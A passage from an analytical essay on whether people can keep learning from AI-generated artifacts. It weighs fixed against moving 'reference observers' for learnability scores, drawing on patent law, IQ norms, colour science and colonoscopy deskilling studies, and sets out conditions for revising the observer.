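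A score based on AI-assisted people represents those who have a tutor of the specified quality. Someone without such a tutor may be unable to learn the same artifact. The score is suitable for guiding a search because it keeps artifacts that unaided learners would narrowly fail to learn.

### Evidence that would decide the question

If understanding usually spreads from experts to other people, an expert score is a reasonable early sign of public benefit. Experts have already explained some machine results. Liu describes how nine mathematicians checked and explained an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture about distances between points in the plane. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, explained a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which an Anthropic researcher had found with Claude. These cases show that experts are willing to write explanations, but not how much anyone learned from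 them. There is similarly little evidence about how much amateurs have learned in Go.

A study could give an unaided transfer test on a machine result to PhD students in the field, mathematicians from other fields and undergraduates. They would take it before an expert published an explanation, soon afterwards and two years later. Comparable people who had not seen the explanation would take the same tests. If only the PhD students improved, the expert's score would be a poor guide to what everyone else gains.

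The other thing to measure is how often outside experts catch errors that insiders miss. Liu reports that OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, although the main conclusions survived revision. This is good evidence that outside checks are worthwhile, but Liu has an interest in the tool, and eleven preprints are a small sample. OSVerify also ran on GPT-6 Astra, so the outsiders depended on OpenAI's own model.

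The sign error in the October release is harder to interpret. Infobae's November article reports that experts detected it, but Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit. A public log of who found each error, and when, would settle such questions.

The log would also allow an estimate of how many errors remain. If insiders find $a$ errors, outsiders find $b$ and both find $c$ of the same ones, the total is roughly

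$$N \approx \frac{ab}{c},$$

and the insiders' catch rate is about $c/b$. Suppose insiders find 20 errors, outsiders find 15, and 10 are the same. The estimated total is 30, and insiders catch about two thirds. The two groups have found 25 different errors, so about five remain.

The estimate assumes that the groups search independently. If both use the same AI, they will tend to find the same errors and miss the same ones. If 14 of the outsiders' 15 errors had also been on the insiders' list, the estimated total would have fallen to about 21, and the insiders' catch rate would have appeared to be 93%, regardless of how many errors the AI had missed.

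Planting errors in the manuscripts avoids this problem, because whoever plants them knows how many there are. Each group could search the same manuscripts separately, once with the developer's AI and once without. If insiders caught nearly every planted error, the developer's own experts might be enough to check for correctness. If outsiders regularly caught errors that insiders missed, the score used for oversight should come from experts the developer doesn't employ.

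## Should the reference observer move upward as tutoring tools improve?

Any kind of person chosen as the reference observer changes over the years. An outside expert can already question a chatbot about a machine-written proof, and next year's chatbot will probably explain it better. An evaluator could use a fixed reference, keeping the same prior knowledge, study budget, tools, test and pass mark even as people and their tools change. The evaluator could instead use a moving reference and revise these from time to time, usually by giving the observer a better tutor.

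### Three answers

With a fixed reference observer, evaluators can tell when artifacts have become too hard for people to learn from. Hughes and colleagues point out that a system whose artifacts outgrow human understanding stops being open-ended for people, because they can no longer learn from it. They think any system worth building should help its human observers keep up. An evaluator who upgrades the observer whenever artifacts get harder may never notice that people have fallen behind. A fixed reference also means that developers can improve their score only by making artifacts easier for people to learn.

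Supporters of a moving reference reply that a fixed observer gradually stops resembling real people. An educated reader in the early 16th century had never seen modern algebraic notation and would have found today's school mathematics unreadable, so an evaluator that still used that reader as its reference would give that mathematics a failing score. If nearly everyone studies with an AI tutor in ten years, a score for people who study alone will describe almost nobody. A search guided by that score would also keep avoiding artifacts that most people could learn.

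The remaining option is to keep a fixed reference and report a moving one beside it. If a person needs 40 hours to learn an artifact alone and 10 hours with a current tutor, the evaluator publishes both numbers. The trend in the unaided time shows how hard the artifacts are getting. The ratio of unaided to tutored time, here 4, is the tutoring multiplier, and its trend shows how much people depend on their tools.

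Reporting both costs more, because the evaluator needs two panels. Developers will also tend to advertise the better number.

### How long a pass lasts

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose a new artifact today takes a person $D$ hours to learn alone, and this time grows at a continuous rate $g$ a year as the system improves. Tutors start out no better than studying alone, but the speed of tutored study grows at rate $u$ a year. An artifact that appears after $t$ years then takes a tutored person

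$$H(t) = D\,\frac{e^{gt}}{e^{ut}} = D\,e^{(g-u)t}$$

hours. If $D$ is below the study budget $B$ and $g$ is above $u$, new artifacts stop passing when $H(t)$ reaches $B$, which happens at

$$t = \frac{\ln(B/D)}{g-u}.$$

Let $D$ be 5 hours, $B$ be 20 hours and $g$ be 0.5, so that each year's artifacts take about 65% longer than the previous year's. These numbers are invented, like those in the worked example. A fixed observer who studies alone has $u = 0$ and fails after 2.8 years. With $u = 0.3$, the observer fails after 6.9 years. If $u$ is at least 0.5, the observer never fails.

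| Year | Hours alone | Hours with a tutor, $u = 0.3$ | Hours with a tutor, $u = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 13.6 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 36.9 | 11.1 | 5 |
| 6 | 100.4 | 16.6 | 5 |
| 8 | 273 | 24.8 | 5 |

The result is most sensitive when tutors improve almost as fast as artifacts get harder. With $u = 0.4$ the observer lasts 13.9 years, and with $u = 0.45$ it lasts 27.7. Two evaluators who disagreed slightly about how fast tutors improve would therefore differ by more than a decade on when people will fall behind. Doubling the study budget to 40 hours gives the fixed observer only another 1.4 years.

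"Never" also depends on the tutor speeding up all of the study. In the worked example, it seemed more natural to assume that a tutor speeds up the prerequisites but not the new artifact. If four of the five hours go to prerequisites and one to the artifact, and the tutor keeps pace only with the prerequisites, the total is $4 + e^{0.5t}$ hours, which reaches 20 after 5.5 years. Even if the tutor taught the prerequisites instantly, the total would reach 20 hours after 6 years, because the artifact alone would take that long by then.

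The right-hand column of the table shows how a moving score can stay perfect while people's own ability to learn does not improve. The tutored observer needs five hours every year and passes. By year 6, the same person without the tutor would need 100 hours, so five hours of studying alone would cover about a twentieth of what the artifact requires. The person does learn each artifact, provided the test is unaided, but the score stays perfect because the tutor improves.

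If people can also use the tool during the test, they may not even learn the artifacts. If a person can answer 30% of the questions alone every year, and the tool improves from answering half of the rest to answering 80% of them, the joint score rises from 65% to 86%.

### The skilled person in patent law

Patent law has long relied on an imaginary observer. In 1851 the US Supreme Court struck down a patent on door knobs made of clay or porcelain, reasoning that an ordinary mechanic could have made the same improvement. Since 1952, US law has refused patents for inventions that would have been obvious to "a person having ordinary skill in the art", usually called the skilled person. To decide how much this person knows, courts consider factors such as the sophistication of the technology and the education of people working in the field.

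In *Everything Is Obvious* (2019), the law professor Ryan Abbott proposed defining patent law's skilled person partly by the technologies that active workers use. Computers already search the literature and find patterns in data, so he reasoned that a worker who has them knows more and finds more things obvious. He argued that once machines that can invent become the standard way to do research in a field, the skilled person should be such a machine. If the law kept the old standard, ordinary workers could routinely patent whatever their machines produced.

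To make the change, Abbott proposed that an examiner first establish how widely people in the field use inventive machines, then describe the machine that best represents the average worker, and finally decide whether that machine would find the invention obvious. He worried that people would struggle to imagine what a machine finds obvious, and suggested checking instead whether standard machines could easily reproduce the invention. He concluded that as machines improve, the bar will keep rising until everything is obvious to a common computer and, without radical changes to the law, nobody can get a patent.

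In April 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office asked the public in the Federal Register (2024) whether the skilled person must be human, how the availability of AI affects that person's level of skill, and how the Office should determine which AI tools are in common use. It also asked about timing, since an AI model may have learned from information newer than the invention in dispute. In an earlier consultation, some respondents thought that widely available AI would naturally raise the skilled person's abilities, as earlier technologies had, while others warned that AI had not yet reached every field. The Office stressed that its questions did not change any rules.

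As of November 2026, the skilled person in patent law was still human. National Law Review's *Obvious to Whom?*, an article for people who draft patents, describes the effect of AI as "evidentiary rather than doctrinal". The legal test stays the same, but lawyers can present evidence that an ordinary worker had powerful tools when the inventor applied for the patent. Courts may not judge an old invention by newer tools, so the evidence about the same invention could be very different in 2019 and 2026. Courts must still consider signs that an invention was not obvious, such as other people's failed attempts.

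Messinger, in *USPTO PHOSITA Still Not a Person with an All-Knowing AI Tool*, reports that the USPTO uses a conventional skilled person as the standard for the language models that help its examiners, although officials are watching the case law. *The Cyborg Skilled In The Art* (2026), an article by the patent attorney firm Marks & Clerk, observes that the skilled person is "not frozen in time" but that British and European courts have yet to decide whether access to AI changes that person's skill.

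This is the closest precedent for a moving reference observer, and evaluators could borrow the rule about dates. A pass would then mean "learnable for the 2026 observer", and nobody could improve an old score by applying a newer tutor. But an evaluator who kept raising the observer would eventually reach one like Abbott's inventive machine, which resembles Hughes and colleagues' alien, and nothing a system made would be novel to it.

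The analogy with patent law fails because the incentives are reversed. Patent applicants have a reason to argue that ordinary workers lack powerful tools, since a better-equipped skilled person makes patents harder to get. But a better-equipped reference observer makes learnability easier to achieve, so developers have a reason to argue that everybody has an excellent tutor. The developers who would benefit from this overestimate are also the people who know the tools best. In addition, patent examiners and judges only imagine the skilled person, whereas a learnability score requires testing real people.

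### Intelligence tests and their changing norms

Publishers of intelligence tests revise the reference group that gives each score its meaning. In simplified form, a person's score is

$$\text{IQ} = 100 + 15\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $x$ is the person's raw result, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation in a sample of people of the same age. When people do better on the test, the publisher tests a new sample and replaces $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The average returns to 100.

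In 1984 James Flynn showed how large a gain these revisions had hidden. He collected studies in which people had taken two tests with norms from different years, and found that they usually scored higher against the older norms. He estimated that Americans had gained about 14 points between 1932 and 1978. Someone with an average result in 1978 would have scored about 114 against the 1932 norms, but the published average was 100 in both years.

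The analogy holds insofar as a moving reference hides the trend. An evaluator who saw only results from a moving learnability reference would miss it, as would someone who saw only the published IQ averages. The evaluator could recover the trend with Flynn's method, by giving one panel both the old and the new version of a test.

Otherwise the two cases differ a good deal. An intelligence score ranks a person against other people, so current norms are clearly better than old ones. A learnability score concerns whether people can learn something within a budget, which a rank cannot establish. Test publishers also measure a new sample of people working unaided before they change the norms, whereas an evaluator who merely assumed that tutors had doubled the speed of learning would have no such measurement. Norms can also fall, as scores did among Norwegian conscripts born after the mid-1970s,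 which is a reason not to design a reference that can move only upward.

### The observer of 1931

Colour scientists kept their original observer and added another. In 1931 the International Commission on Illumination, known as the CIE, adopted a "standard observer" from experiments in which 17 people matched colours by mixing three lights. This observer is a table of three functions, $\bar x$, $\bar y$ and $\bar z$, of the wavelength $\lambda$. For a light with spectrum $S(\lambda)$, one calculates

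$$X = \int S(\lambda)\,\bar x(\lambda)\,d\lambda,$$

and gets $Y$ and $Z$ from the other two functions in the same way. Two lights look the same to the standard observer if all three numbers agree.

In the experiments behind the 1931 observer, people looked at a disc about as wide as a thumb at arm's length. Colour matches differ slightly over larger areas, so in 1964 the CIE added a second observer for wide fields of view and kept the first. Laboratories state which observer they used, and two paints that match for one may not match for the other. The 1931 observer is known to understate people's sensitivity to violet light, but its users have kept it because decades of measurements depend on it.

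This supports publishing a fixed and a moving score side by side. Old measurements keep their meaning, and each observer suits different conditions, much as solitary and tutored study are different conditions. The precedent also suggests that an imperfect fixed reference can be worth keeping.

But the 1931 observer is a table of numbers, and human eyes have changed very little since then. An evaluator who wants a fixed learnability observer has to recruit new people for every test, and those people will have grown up with different schools and tools. The observer can therefore change even if its written specification stays the same.

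To compare panels from different years, an evaluator can give each new panel a few old artifacts that nobody has published. If an artifact took the 2026 panel 10 hours and takes the 2031 panel 12, the evaluator can divide the 2031 panel's other times by 1.2 for a rough comparison. This correction assumes that the new panel is slower by the same factor on every artifact, so several old artifacts would be safer than one.

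### When unaided ability falls

The best-known evidence that routine use of AI can weaken people's skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen, and a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that using it raised the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma by 8.1 percentage points.

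Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

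Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

The centres did not randomly choose when to start using AI, and there was no comparison group of doctors who never had it. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, and more often men, which raises it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the season or other trends could have contributed, and found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. In Budzyń and colleagues' data, the average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but the drop was not statistically significant, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

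A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The table gives the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

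| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' gain while using AI was statistically significant. Their rate stayed above its starting point after the software was removed, but the difference nearly disappeared after adjusting for how many examinations each doctor had done in each phase. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the gains to last, so the result is evidence against both lasting improvement and loss of skill.

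The trial can't rule out a moderate loss, since the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial also used different software and counted polyps instead of adenomas. But it has a longer follow-up than the Polish study and was planned to compare each doctor with their own earlier results, so I would give it at least as much weight.

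People who learn with AI from the beginning may respond differently. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six doctors' independent work after training. Those who had trained with AI did better on quality measures, but with so few doctors, differences in talent could explain the result.

None of these studies measured how quickly doctors learn something new, so their relevance to learnability is indirect. But if experts who use AI every day gradually lose unaided skill, "an expert with ten years of training" will describe a weaker person in 2036 than in 2026. An evaluator who tested the experts available in 2036 would have to assume less prior knowledge, perhaps by counting some prerequisites as forgotten. This matters most for oversight, where the relevant observer is the person who will supervise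 the system and the skills of earlier experts offer no protection.

To include this in the growth formula, let $w$ be the rate at which solitary study slows down because people's skills weaken. The time until failure becomes

$$t = \frac{\ln(B/D)}{g-u+w}.$$

With $w = 0.1$, the observer who studies alone fails after 2.3 years instead of 2.8. The observer whose tutor improves at 0.3 a year fails after 4.6 years instead of 6.9, because part of the tutor's progress makes up for the lost skill.

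### Passes that expire

A pass can also expire because the system keeps changing. Sheth and colleagues describe this problem for safety certificates. At time $t$, an observer estimates the risk $R_t$ of a system's artifacts and accepts those whose risk is at most $\epsilon$. The certificate fails if

$$\exists\, t<t'<t^*:\quad R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon,$$

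that is, if an artifact $A_{t'}$ looks safe but some later artifact $A_{t^*}$ does not. They give a similar condition for alignment with human values.

Their argument concerns safety, but it also applies to learnability if we replace the risk with study hours and $\epsilon$ with the budget $B$. In the growth example, an artifact that takes five hours passes today, and one that appears three years later takes 22 hours and fails. The first artifact still passes for the same observer, but the system no longer does, so it would be wrong to call the whole system "learnable" based on the first test.

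Sheth and colleagues suggest that evaluators adapt their criteria as a system gains abilities. Harder tests can keep up with the system, but giving the observer better tools can conceal how far the system has moved ahead of people. The argument about expiry therefore supports repeated testing with any observer, but it isn't by itself a reason to move the reference observer upward.

The growth formula can help determine how often to repeat the test. If the newest artifacts take 10 hours alone and $g$ is 0.5, the fixed observer has ln(20/10)/0.5 = 1.4 years left, so a yearly test would probably catch the failure in time and a test every three years would not. Sheth and colleagues also propose complexity budgets, which limit how much each artifact may differ from the one before. These would lower $g$. With $g = 0.3$, the fixed observer lasts 4.6 years, and a tutor that improves at 0.3 a year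 keeps up indefinitely.

### Access, outages and the seller's interest

Not everyone will have the tutor that a moving reference assumes. In year 6 of the growth example, an artifact takes 16.6 hours to learn with the tutor that improves at 0.3 a year and 100 hours without it. If 60% of people have such a tutor, the artifact passes under the moving reference even though the other 40% cannot learn it in time. The evaluator could instead assume only tools that nearly everybody has, as we already assume pen and paper. That would solve most of the problem, but the reference would then move much more slowly than the best tutors improve. In the meantime, group profiles can show who is missing out.

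People with equal access to tutoring tools may still gain unequally, as the Kenyan entrepreneurs with an AI mentor did. The average could therefore improve enough to justify raising the reference observer while some people fell further behind.

A tutor can also go offline, become too expensive, or disappear when its maker withdraws a version. Losing the tutor does little harm to people who have already learned an artifact and passed an unaided test, but it is a serious problem for someone who must understand a new artifact quickly, such as an overseer deciding whether to stop a system. If the same company runs the system and the tutor, both may fail at the same time.

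We accept this kind of dependence on electricity, but hospitals keep generators. The equivalent here would be a second tutor from another supplier and some people who can still work without either. If the 8.1-point gain with AI and the 6-point loss without it in the colonoscopy studies both applied to the same doctors, patients would benefit overall only if the software ran in more than about 43% of examinations. The two figures come from different studies, so this is only an illustration.

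The objection I find hardest to answer is that a company could both sell the tutor and influence the bar. A developer whose artifacts fail can make them clearer, build a better tutor, or persuade the evaluator to assume one. Persuasion is the easiest. In the worked example, estimating the multiplier at 2.9 instead of 2.7 was enough to pass the long proof for 70% of the population, and a company's own study could easily be off by that much.

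A developer who builds a better tutor deserves some credit, because people learn faster with it. Scoring therefore shouldn't ignore every tool that a developer sells. An independent evaluator can measure how much the tool helps people without relying on the company's claims.

### When raising the observer would be justified

These arguments suggest six conditions for an upward revision.

1. People who studied with the tool keep their advantage on an unaided test months later.
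2. The gains appear in every major group, including people who can't afford the best tools.
3. Somebody who doesn't sell the tool measures them.
4. Most of the people whom the observer represents already use a tool of that quality, and more than one supplier offers it.
5. The evaluator announces the revision before seeing which artifacts it would rescue, and keeps reporting the old reference.
6. The same kind of evidence can move the observer back down.

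A delayed test shows whether learning lasts. Suppose solitary learners study an artifact for 10 hours and tutored learners for 5, and both pass a test the next day. Six months later, solitary learners need another hour to reach the pass mark again, and tutored learners need 6. Both groups have then spent 11 hours, so the tutor's multiplier is 1, although it looked like 2 after the first test. A delayed test can still miss some losses of skill. The Polish doctors seem to have become worse at something they had learned decades earlier, which no test of newly learned material would have detected. An evaluator should therefore also check periodically whether regular users of the tool have become slower at learning without it.

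The condition about groups answers the objection about access, but it can block a good revision just because one group of 40 people did slightly worse by chance. It would be more sensible to name a few groups in advance, retest any that seem to do worse, and block the revision only if they do worse again.

Independent measurement addresses the seller's conflict of interest but causes delay. A careful trial with a six-month follow-up may take two years, and by then the tool will be out of date. If the reference always lags two years behind a tutor that improves at 0.3 a year, the moving observer in the growth example fails after 3.9 years instead of 6.9. The fixed observer fails after 2.8 years, so the delay removes most of the benefit of moving, but not all of it. I think the delay is acceptable because it leads to the safer kind of error. The evaluator will sometimes call an artifact too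 hard when people with the newest tutor could learn it.

To judge whether a tool is in common use, evaluators could follow Abbott's first step and survey the field before describing its typical tools. The patent office's question about which tools count as common has no settled answer, but a survey would at least replace guesses. Asking for more than one supplier also reduces the harm from outages, provided the suppliers don't depend on the same underlying model or data centre.

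Changes to the reference observer should be announced in advance because Hughes and colleagues' definition requires the observer to fix the loss without knowledge of the system. An evaluator who raised the observer's level because this year's artifacts had begun to fail would break the spirit of that rule. During each revision, one panel should also study the same artifacts under the old and new specifications, as Flynn's method requires, so that readers can tell how much of a change in the score came from the revision.

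The last condition will be unpopular because people don't like to announce that experts have become less able. Without it, the reference could only rise, and it would not reflect any loss of skill.

Neither GPT Tutor nor the Harvard tutor would have met these conditions. GPT Tutor did not raise scores on the unaided exam, and the Harvard tutor's developers ran its trial themselves, for only two weeks.
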